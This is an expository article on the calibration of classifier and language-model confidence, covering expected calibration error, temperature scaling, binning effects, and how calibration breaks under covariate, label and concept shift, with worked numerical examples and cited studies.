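# Model reliability under distribution shift and continual learning: calibration and model selection

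## What it means for a model's confidence to be calibrated

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as the animal shown in a photograph or the most likely disease given a patient's record. Most classifiers also attach a probability to each answer, and people act on that number. A hospital might let software clear the scans to which it assigns a 99% probability of being normal and send the rest to a radiologist. If the software is wrong about one in ten of the scans it clears, no radiologist will see those mistakes.

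A model's confidence is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns match how often the predicted outcomes occur. The idea predates machine learning. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) traces it to early work on weather forecasting. If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days when she announces a 70% chance of rain. Engineers usually check a classifier in the same way, on data that resemble its training data. If they later apply the classifier to different data or train it further, its probabilities can become inaccurate without any visible sign.

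### From raw scores to a confidence

A neural network produces one raw score for each class, called a logit. A logit can be any number, so it has to be converted before it can be read as a probability. The usual conversion is the softmax function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. The outputs are positive and add up to one. For example, a network that tells cats from dogs might give a photograph the logits 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". Since e² is 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, "cat" gets a probability of 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88, and "dog" gets the remaining 0.12. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, and its *confidence* is that probability, so here it answers "cat" with confidence 0.88.

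Language models also use a softmax to pick the next word fragment. When asked how sure they are, they can write out a percentage, which researchers call verbalized confidence. The same calibration checks apply to this percentage, even though it does not come from a softmax over the possible answers.

A model is *calibrated* if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a share p is correct, whatever the value of p. In symbols, P(answer correct | confidence = p) = p. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it concretely: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. This definition covers the top answer alone. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, imagine a diagnosis of 50% benign tumour, 10% aggressive cancer and 40% something else. The patient has good reason to care about the 10%, and a calibrated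 top answer guarantees nothing about it. Stricter definitions take in every class, but they are hard to check when there are many classes, so most experiments stay with the top answer. (Some models return a set of answers instead, and there the property to check is coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the correct one.)

### The reliability diagram and the expected calibration error

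A *reliability diagram* groups a model's predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7. It plots each bin's accuracy, the share of its predictions that are correct, on the vertical axis against confidence on the horizontal axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues drew these diagrams for two networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The points for LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, stayed close to the diagonal. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate overall, but its points fell well below the diagonal.

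A reliability diagram does not show how many predictions stand behind each point, so a dramatic gap may concern a handful of cases. The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, weights each gap by the size of its bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, grouped into two bins. The first bin holds 60 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.90, and 48 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.80. The second holds 40 with a mean confidence of 0.60, and 26 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.65. The model is overconfident by 0.10 in the first bin and underconfident by 0.05 in the second. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

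The ECE was between 4% and 10% on most of the datasets and networks that Guo and colleagues tried, but it was 16.53% for the ResNet on CIFAR-100. Their explanation starts from the training objective, the log-loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further by becoming more confident. Late in training on CIFAR-100, the share of wrong answers on test data fell from 29% to 27%, but the network's probabilities got worse, as measured by log-loss.

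Guo and colleagues thought this was a general trend in modern networks, but it did not last. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured 180 image models and found that some of the most accurate, including the Vision Transformers, were among the best calibrated. Some recent language models are overconfident and others underconfident. In the question-answering audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90 to 100% for almost every answer. For the 123 answers in that range in the audit's "clean" condition, its mean stated confidence was 98.5% and its accuracy was 83%. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four question types in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 questions.

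### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues recommended *temperature scaling*, which divides all logits by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax. At temperature 1, the logits (2, 0) give a confidence of 0.88. At temperature 2, they become (1, 0), and the confidence drops to 2.72 / 3.72, or 0.73. Very high temperatures push all classes towards equal probability, and temperatures near zero push the top class towards 1. The order of the logits never changes, so the answer is still "cat" and the model's accuracy does not change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear transformation of the logits has this property. They also trace the method to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated.

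To find T, one picks the value that gives the lowest log-loss on labelled examples held out from training. If the cat-and-dog network always produced a gap of 2 between its logits and was right 73% of the time, the fitted temperature would be close to 2. Guo and colleagues used this method to reduce the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. The fit can fail on a small set. If the model gets every example in the set right, the best temperature is zero, and the rescaled model assigns probability 1 to every prediction it makes.

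A single temperature also cannot correct overconfidence in some predictions and underconfidence in others. In the earlier example of 100 predictions, assuming two classes and the same confidence throughout each bin, the log-loss is lowest at a temperature of about 1.5, which lowers 0.90 to 0.81 and 0.60 to 0.57. The ECE halves, from 0.08 to 0.04, but the 40 predictions that were already underconfident are now underconfident by 0.08 instead of 0.05. The procedure also assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that the examples used for fitting come from the same distribution as the data on which the model will work.

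### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A more accurate model is not always better calibrated. A model that is right 55% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.55 is calibrated, but nearly everyone would prefer a model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 0.99, even though that model is overconfident. Among the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench*, the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

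A model's confidence can rank its answers well without being calibrated. Good ranking means that right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones, so a user can send the doubtful cases to a person. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a model for its chance of resolving each of 87 open research problems in mathematics and then had it try. The mean stated chance was 0.617, but the success rate was 0.103. This overconfidence produced a large ECE of 0.513, yet the AUROC was 0.714. The stated chances would have badly misled a mathematician who read them as probabilities, but they would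 have been of some help in deciding which problems to try first.

### The model that always states the base rate

A model can also be perfectly calibrated but useless. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns every image a 0.5 probability of being a cat, in a collection that is half cats and half dogs. The model is perfectly calibrated because half the images are cats, but its output doesn't help tell cats from dogs. Any classifier's confidence can be calibrated in the same way, by measuring its overall accuracy and reporting that figure as the confidence of every answer.

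Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tested this on a Vision Transformer with 85.14% accuracy on ImageNet photographs. They estimated the model's average accuracy on 10,000 labelled images, then used that average as the confidence for every prediction on 40,000 others. This reduced the ECE from 9.42% to 0.18%, compared with 2.59% for temperature scaling, and left the accuracy unchanged. Judged by accuracy and ECE, the two figures that many papers report, the constant is much the better method, even though it gives every prediction the same confidence. Its log-loss is much worse, at 1.45 compared with 0.57 for temperature scaling.

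The 100 predictions are a small example of this. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between each prediction's confidence and its outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

| Confidence for the 60 and for the 40 | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.60, as given | 0.08 | 0.194 | 0.59 |
| 0.81 and 0.57, at temperature 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.190 | 0.59 |
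| 0.74 for all | 0 | 0.192 | 0.50 |

The Brier score is the sum of a squared calibration error and a term that shrinks as the model better separates likely successes from likely failures. For the original confidences, these parts are 0.007 and 0.187. Giving every prediction a confidence of 0.74 removes the first part and raises the second to 0.192. The resulting score is still slightly better than the original, because the model's confidences held little information, but it is worse than the score from temperature scaling.

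Anyone who selects models by calibration error alone will therefore pick the constant whenever the pool contains one, and will otherwise lean towards the model whose confidences stay closest to the average. In practice, *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), a study of language models, stops highlighting the best ECE in some of its results because methods that make all scores nearly equal reach values near zero. A slightly miscalibrated model can be more useful than a perfectly calibrated one. In *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) compare two weather forecasters in a place where it rains on 50% of days. The first always announces a 50% chance of rain, while the second is certain and right on 99% of days and slightly miscalibrated on the rest. For any decision that depends on the weather, following the second forecaster gives an average outcome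 at least as good as following the first.

It makes sense to read ECE alongside accuracy and a score that rewards separation, such as the log-loss or the Brier score. Even then, calibration may not determine which model to choose. Minderer and colleagues compared two image models, one with a classification error lower by 0.08 and the other with an ECE lower by 0.009, in a setting where the user incurs a fixed penalty for setting aside doubtful predictions. As long as the user set aside no more than 70% of cases, the more accurate model had the lower total penalty. Different penalties could change the result.

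### Why the measured error depends on the bins

The ECE figures above depend on the choice of bins. If all 100 predictions go into a single bin, the mean confidence is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.74, so the ECE falls from 0.08 to 0.04. It falls because the overconfidence of the 60 partly cancels the underconfidence of the 40. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning can underestimate calibration error but never overestimate it. For a recalibrated network on ImageNet, they found that the usual 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, when the true error was at least twice that.

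Adding bins does not solve the problem when data are limited. If 100 predictions have slightly different confidences, all very close to 0.80, and 80 are right, the ECE with a single bin is zero. With one bin per prediction, each right answer has a gap of 0.2 and each wrong one a gap of 0.8, so the same predictions have an ECE of 0.32. This kind of noise favours forecasts that vary little. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that a constant forecast can even score better than the true probabilities on a finite sample. The measure it proposes avoids this by placing the boundary between two bins at random and averaging over all its possible positions.

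The noise can distort model selection because it adds more to the ECE of models whose accuracy is near 50% than to that of very accurate ones. The number of bins can therefore change which model looks better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues found that, within one family of image models, more accurate models had a higher ECE with some bin counts and a lower ECE with others.

No estimator removes the difficulty entirely. Chatterjee and Barber state the limit precisely for two classes and squared gaps. If a model's outputs cover some interval around 0.5, then for any estimator there is a data distribution on which it is off by at least 0.125 on average, however large the sample. Their own estimator uses no bins. It sorts the predictions by probability, takes the difference between outcome and probability for each, multiplies the differences of neighbours, and averages the products. On average,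 the result never exceeds the true error, and it is close to it unless the miscalibration varies sharply between nearby probabilities.

### Opposite errors in two groups

Some overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out no matter how the bins are chosen. Suppose a classifier reports a confidence of 0.80 for each of 50 street photographs taken by day and 50 taken at night, and classifies 45 of the day photographs and 35 of the night ones correctly. It is right on 80 of the 100 photographs, so it is perfectly calibrated by the definition, even though its confidence is 0.10 too low for the day photographs and 0.10 too high for the night ones.

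In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for such groups in 12 language models on four benchmarks, without defining the groups in advance. They trained a small network to place inputs with similar calibration errors near one another, then checked the groups it found on fresh test data. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, the worse group's calibration error exceeded the overall figure by at least 0.06, and on average that group made up 41% of the test examples. Temperature scaling reduced the overall error but often increased it for inputs that had been well calibrated. All 12 were base models, without the later training that turns them into assistants, so the pattern in finished products may differ. Calibration can also differ between classes. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), a study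 of clinical classifiers, found a much larger calibration error for patients who had a condition than for those who did not, with every number of bins it tried.

### When the data change

The street-photograph classifier has a perfect score because day and night photographs are evenly mixed. The *source distribution* is the distribution of the labeled data on which engineers trained and validated a model. The *target distribution* is the distribution of the data the model is given in use, usually without labels. Any difference between the two is a *distribution shift*.

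Three kinds of shift matter most. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change in frequency, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. For example, a camera may now be used mostly at night, but a given picture is as likely to show a cyclist as before. Under *label shift*, the classes change in frequency, but the inputs within each class stay the same. Flu, for instance, is more common in January than in July, but its symptoms are the same. Under *concept shift*, the probability of a label given the input changes, as when someone who used to read newsletters starts treating them as junk mail. Covariate shift and label shift have standard correction formulas, but concept shift has no general one, because unlabelled data are not enough to determine how the labels have changed.

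*Continual learning* means training one model on a sequence of tasks without full access to the data of earlier tasks. A persistent problem is *forgetting*, in which later training reduces performance on earlier tasks. In *Calibration of Continual Learning Models*, Li, Piccoli and colleagues (2024) split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes each. A network that learned all 100 classes together reached 64% accuracy. One that learned the tasks in sequence, with no precautions against forgetting, ended at 8%, below the 10% it would have reached by recognising only the last ten classes. A common precaution is to keep a *replay buffer*, a small store of examples from earlier tasks, and mix those examples into later training. With a replay buffer, accuracy was 40%.

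## Why calibration on the training distribution does not carry over to new data

When a model is calibrated on a distribution, its confidence matches its accuracy on average over inputs from that distribution. If the distribution changes, these averages can change too, even if the model gives each input the same answer and confidence as before. The kind of shift determines how far confidence drifts from accuracy and whether the gap can be corrected without new labels.

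### When the mix of inputs changes

Suppose a classifier labels sharp and blurred photographs and gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. It is right on 90% of the sharp photographs and 60% of the blurred ones. If the source distribution contains two sharp photographs for every blurred one, the overall accuracy is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the classifier is perfectly calibrated. If the target distribution contains two blurred photographs for every sharp one, the accuracy falls to 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.7. The confidence is still 0.8, so the ECE rises from 0 to 0.1. This is a pure covariate shift, because the proportions of sharp and blurred photographs change while the difficulty of each kind stays the same.

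If a share s of the photographs comes from A, the accuracy is 0.6 + 0.3s, which equals 0.8 only when s is 2/3. As with the day and night photographs, opposite errors in the two groups cancelled only because of the mix. A classifier with a confidence of 0.9 in A and 0.6 in B would be calibrated at every mix. Calibration on average can be relied on to survive a change of inputs only if it also held within the groups whose frequencies change. Otherwise, with many groups, the errors might cancel again under some new mix, but only by chance.

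A model can be accurate overall and still make systematic errors within subgroups. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, compared a linear model with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, in simulations with known subgroups. The forest was often more accurate overall but could have larger systematic errors within the subgroups. The same problem affects software that estimates whether a genetic variant is harmful. *Calibrated Variant Effect Prediction at the Residue Level Using Conditional Score Distributions* (2025) corrects such software separately for different kinds of position in a protein, which improved both the calibration and the ranking of the variants. The two-region classifier shows why ranking can improve. Its AUROC on the source mix is 0.50 when it predicts 0.8 everywhere, but rises to 0.71 when it predicts 0.9 in A and 0.6 in B.

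There is also evidence that miscalibration within groups is often mild. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues studied models ranging from decision trees to fine-tuned language models with 90 million parameters. Models that were calibrated without any adjustment tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups too. This seems to conflict with the hidden groups that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found in language models. One possible reason is that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar searched for the groups with the worst calibration, while the usual test uses groups defined in advance, such as by ethnicity or income.

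### Weighting the source data to resemble the target

Under covariate shift, labelled source data can still reveal the accuracy on the target. Write p(x) for the frequency of an input x in the source distribution, q(x) for its frequency in the target, and a(x) for the probability that the model is right on x. Covariate shift means that a(x) is the same in both. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) gives

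target accuracy = sum over x of q(x) × a(x) = sum over x of p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × a(x)

The ratio w(x) = q(x) / p(x) is the *importance weight*. The last expression is an average over the source distribution, where labels exist, with each example weighted by w(x).

In the two-region example, the weight is (1/3) / (2/3) = 0.5 in A and (2/3) / (1/3) = 2 in B. Suppose there are 300 labelled source photographs, 200 from A with 180 right answers and 100 from B with 60 right answers. The weighted number of right answers is 0.5 × 180 + 2 × 60 = 210. Dividing by 300 gives 0.7, the target accuracy.

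The identity holds for any quantity computed separately for each example. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) applies it to the calibration loss, which lets engineers recalibrate for the target using only source labels. In the example, assuming two classes, the weighted log-loss is lowest at a temperature of about 1.64, which lowers the confidence from 0.8 to 0.7. The classifier is then calibrated on the target mix, but it is still underconfident by 0.2 in A and overconfident by 0.1 in B, so the next change in the mix will make it miscalibrated again.

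Computing the weights requires only unlabelled inputs. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, write the weights as odds. In a pool of equal numbers of source and target photographs, two thirds of those from region A come from the source and one third from the target. The weight for A is the odds of target to source, 0.5, and the same calculation for B gives 2. Real inputs rarely fall into two distinct regions, so the usual approach is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and take the odds from its output. *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (2020) does this with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier.

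Kim and colleagues also use *multicalibration*, which means calibration within many overlapping groups at once, to try to prepare a model for a shift before anyone has seen the target. Their version requires the source average of c(x) × (outcome − prediction) to be close to zero for every function c in a chosen collection. A function might be 1 in region B and 0 elsewhere, or it might vary smoothly. By the importance-weight identity, the target average of (outcome − prediction) equals the source average of w(x) × (outcome − prediction). If w is in the collection, both averages are close to zero, so the model's average prediction is close to the average outcome in the target. Stronger versions extend this guarantee to each level of confidence. Ye and Li stress that the benefit depends on how well the collection can represent the actual weights. For example, multicalibrating a model by age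 and sex provides no guarantee against a change of camera.

### Where the source has no data

The derivation divides by p(x), so every input that occurs in the target must also occur in the source. This is the *overlap condition*. Suppose the target contains equal shares of A, B and a new region C, such as infrared photographs, which the source lacks. Regions A and B contribute 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 to the target accuracy. Region C contributes anything from 0 to 1/3, so the true accuracy could lie anywhere between 0.50 and 0.83. Engineers often weight the source data and rescale the weights to average one, which gives 0.75 here. That figure is correct only if the model's accuracy on C equals its average accuracy on A and B, and nothing in the data supports that assumption. A classifier trained to separate source from target may not reveal the gap either, because it can only assign weights to existing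 source examples.

Weighting can also be unreliable when the source and target overlap only slightly. If region B makes up 1% of the source and half of the target, each source example from B has a weight of 50. Among 1,000 labelled examples, about ten come from B, and those ten determine half of the estimate. If accuracy in B is 0.6, the standard error of the estimated target accuracy is about 0.08, compared with about 0.01 for source accuracy. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) notes that reweighted temperature scaling relies on the weights being bounded, which they may not be.

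### When the class frequencies change

Label shift, in which the proportion of each class changes but the features within each class do not, needs a different correction. Suppose a clinic checks its diagnostic software in January, when 500 of 1,000 patients with a cough have flu. The software assigns a flu probability of 0.8 to 100 of the patients with flu and 25 of the others. This probability is accurate, since 100 of these 125 patients have flu. In July, only 100 of 1,000 patients with a cough have flu. Because the symptoms within each class are the same as before, the software assigns 0.8 to the same share of each class, which is now 20 of the 100 patients with flu and 45 of the 900 others. Only 20 of these 65 patients, or 31%, have flu.

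Bayes' rule gives the same result without the head count. The odds of flu given the symptoms are the odds of flu in the population multiplied by a factor that depends only on how typical the symptoms are of each class. Label shift leaves that factor alone, so

new odds = old odds × (new class odds / old class odds)

A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. The class odds fall from 1 to 1/9, so the new odds are 4/9 and the new probability is 4/13, or 0.31. With more than two classes, the correction is to multiply the probability of each class y by q(y) / p(y), its frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the source, and rescale the results to add up to one. This ratio is again an importance weight, but for classes instead of inputs.

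The correction changes the answer here from "flu" to "no flu". Temperature scaling cannot do that, because it preserves the order of the logits. Correcting for label shift adds the logarithm of each class's weight to that class's logit, which can change the order. The correction also uses the probabilities of all classes, so with more than two classes it may give wrong results if only the model's top answer is calibrated.

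Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, consider the label shift assumption reasonable where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Reweighting also requires every class in the target data to occur in the source data. If a new virus arrives in July, the source data from January contains no cases of it, so no weight can account for it.

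### Estimating the new class frequencies

The clinic still has to estimate how common flu is in July without testing anyone. Counting the patients the software flags gives the wrong number, because the count includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. But the clinic can use its labelled January data to measure how often the software makes each kind of mistake. Suppose the software flags 80% of patients with flu and 10% of the others. Under label shift, these rates also hold in July. If q is the share of July patients with flu, the software flags a share of 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q). If it flags 17% of them, then q = (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10, so 10% of the July patients have flu.

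With many classes, the error rates form a table called a *confusion matrix*, C. Its entry in row i and column j is the share of class j that the model labels as i. If the vector q contains the unknown class frequencies in the target data and m contains the frequencies of the model's answers there, then m = Cq, and inverting the matrix gives q = C⁻¹m. In machine learning, this method is called black box shift estimation (BBSE). The two-class version is older and is known in statistics as "adjusted classify and count". *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) uses this kind of adjustment to estimate how many summaries submitted by crowd workers came from a language model.

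The estimate is less stable when the classifier is worse at telling the two groups apart. In the clinic, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of 1.4 points in q, because the formula divides by 0.7. If the software flagged 60% of patients with flu and 50% of the others, the formula would divide by 0.1, and the same error would become ten points. If it flagged both groups at the same rate, the formula would divide by zero and q could not be estimated.

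More seriously, the error rates themselves may change. Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* that this happens under covariate shift. Suppose the software catches 90% of flu cases in children and 50% in elderly patients, and wrongly flags 10% of patients without flu in both groups. If half of the flu cases in the source are children, the measured detection rate is 70%. The clinic then sends the software to a nursing home, where 40% of those with a cough have flu, the same rate as among elderly patients in the source. The software flags 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 26% of them, so the formula returns (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10), or 27%, instead of the true 40%. Linder and colleagues show that calibration conditional on the input features is enough to avoid this bias.

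So engineers have to decide which kind of shift they are facing. Suppose a model predicts 0.8, and this is the true probability given everything in the input. If the shift affects only the inputs, 0.8 remains correct. If it affects only the class frequencies, as in the clinic, the correct figure is 0.31. In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) observe that users often do not know which assumption holds, and that both can fail at once. Their example is a company that predicts which customers will leave. Two years on, the rate of leaving has risen in some states and fallen in others. They propose an intermediate assumption, in which the labels and a few features shift together, but the distribution of the remaining features given those stays the same. Unlabelled data can identify such a shift if the remaining features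 differ enough between the cases. They also note that without some restriction of this kind, target accuracy cannot be estimated from unlabelled data.

### When the labels themselves change

The corrections so far are no longer justified under concept shift, where the correct labels for the same inputs change. In the two-region example, suppose the source mix stays at 2 to 1, but the correct labels in region A change so that the classifier is right there only 40% of the time. Its overall accuracy falls to 2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.47. The inputs are as frequent as before, so every importance weight is 1 and the weighted estimate stays at 0.8. No other weights would correct the estimate, because a weighted average of the two source accuracies, 0.9 and 0.6, can't be lower than 0.6.

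Weights that depend on both the input and the label would work in principle. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends multicalibration to concept shift this way, with groups defined by inputs and outcomes together. The guarantee requires the collection of functions to include the ratio of target to source frequency for each pair of input and label. Calculating that ratio for a particular target requires target labels, because it depends on how often each label occurs with each input there.

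The same paper describes concept shift as especially common in tabular data, because of missing variables and confounding. A missing variable can turn covariate shift into concept shift. Suppose nobody recorded whether each photograph came from A or B, and the image doesn't reveal it. When the ratio of A to B changes from 2:1 to 1:2, the recorded inputs look the same, but the probability that the classifier is right on any of them drops from 0.8 to 0.7. An engineer who knew the sources could treat this as covariate shift and correct it with two weights, but without that information the engineer sees no change in the inputs and can't calculate the weights.

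### One temperature for many domains

Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, found the two-region pattern in real networks. They used ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as pixelation or simulated snow, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. With the clean photographs, this makes 76 *domains*, or sets of data that each come from a single setting. When they fitted one temperature to a ResNet-50 on the pooled data, the model looked well calibrated on the pooled data but had much larger calibration errors on individual domains.

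Their remedy is a separate temperature for each input. They first fit an ordinary temperature on labelled data from each domain. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the domain's temperature from the network's representation of each image in the layer just before the logits. The regression can then give a temperature for a new image whose domain is unknown. In the two-region example, again with two classes, the fitted temperatures would be about 0.63 for A and 3.4 for B. These change a confidence of 0.8 to 0.9 in A and 0.6 in B. If the representation separates the regions, the classifier is calibrated at every mix of the two.

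The table gives the ECE in percent, averaged over domains, for three of the ten combinations of network and dataset that Yu and colleagues tested. RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells from different experiments.

| Data and network | Domains | No rescaling | One temperature | Temperature per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | used for fitting | 7.36 | 5.80 | 3.84 |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | new | 6.87 | 5.70 | 4.55 |
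| ImageNet-C, BiT-M-R50 | used for fitting | 6.93 | 6.99 | 3.86 |
| ImageNet-C, BiT-M-R50 | new | 6.32 | 6.50 | 4.30 |
| RxRx1, ResNeXt-50 | used for fitting | 25.30 | 9.39 | 3.13 |
| RxRx1, ResNeXt-50 | new | 20.71 | 11.80 | 5.07 |

For BiT-M-R50, a single temperature was slightly worse than none. Setting a temperature for each input gave the lowest average error in every case, though it did slightly worse than a single temperature on some individual domains. ImageNet-C is a relatively easy test of new domains because Yu and colleagues fitted the method on clean images and severities 1 and 5, and the new domains were the severities in between, 2 to 4. RxRx1 is a harder test, with four experiments for fitting and 14 new ones, and the error on new domains stayed clearly above the error on known ones. Consistent with this, their theoretical bound grows with the distance between the new domain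 and the closest mixture of known domains. The method also needs labelled data from several domains, which many users do not have.

### Shortcut features

A *shortcut feature* correlates with the label in the source data but not in the setting where people will use the model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink. The ink was a good predictor because doctors had drawn it around lesions they already thought were cancerous. Doctors who use a model to help them reach that judgement will not have marked the lesions yet.

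Suppose half of the lesions in a set of photographs are cancerous, and ink appears next to 90% of the cancerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. A model that looks only at the ink is right 90% of the time, so if it gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, it is perfectly calibrated. In a clinic where no lesion has ink, the model labels every lesion harmless with confidence 0.9. If half of them are cancerous, it is right only 50% of the time. Calibration tests on the original photographs would not have detected the problem, and temperature scaling on them would have left the confidence at 0.9.

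In a case like this, a model that avoids the shortcut is less accurate on the source data. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, and the ink reflects some of that knowledge. D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a situation in which a model without the shortcut would do just as well on the source data, but nothing in training favors that model.

### Equal on the source, different on the target

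D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many different models that perform equally well on held-out source data. A standard epidemic model shows how this happens. Early in an epidemic, the number of infections grows at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. We can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β and D separately. For example, the growth rate is 0.3 both when β = 1.3 and D = 1 and when β = 0.4 and D = 10, so both versions fit the first weeks equally well. But at the peak, about 3% of the population is infected at once in the first version and about 40% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the initial value of D used in the fitting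 procedure.

Neural networks have far more adjustable numbers than this, and chance plays a similar role. A *random seed* determines, among other things, the starting values of the weights and the order of the training examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from the same starting point, varying the seed and the way they initialised the new weights. They compared how much accuracy varied across copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on photographs corrupted at the highest severity, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

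| Test data | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The spread was more than ten times as large under some corruptions, but only two to three times as large under changed brightness. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of which copies would do best on the corrupted ones. It was a somewhat better predictor for BiT on ObjectNet, with a rank correlation of 0.47. A similar experiment with language used 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, made from five pretraining runs with 20 fine-tuning runs each. Their accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another ranged only from 83.4% to 84.4%. On HANS, a test in which word overlap no longer gives away the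 answer, the ranking of the versions was almost unrelated to their ranking on the ordinary test (a correlation of 0.07). The ordinary test was more informative about performance on sentences with spelling errors, where the correlation was about 0.4.

The most direct evidence on calibration comes from ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and differ only in the random initialisation of their fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues compared the reliability diagrams of two of them for five types of camera. The diagrams were nearly identical for the four types used in training but differed markedly for the fifth, which was absent from the training data. A hospital that had checked both models on the familiar cameras would have had no reason to prefer either. The comparison covers one pair of models and only 287 photographs from the new camera, so it shows that calibration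 can diverge this way but not how often.

Later work has narrowed the claim. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, Jordan (2023) asked how much of the variation between seeds is real and how much comes from testing on a finite set of images. He trained 60,000 copies of a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and split the test set in half. The quarter of copies that scored best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other, so a seed's apparent advantage on the source distribution is almost entirely due to chance. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, he estimated the real standard deviation at 0.034 points on ImageNet itself and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a shifted test set. The differences after a shift are therefore real, but ordinary validation provides almost no way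 to detect them. They can also be small. Among 50 such networks, one would expect to find a pair that differs by more than one point on ImageNet-Sketch.

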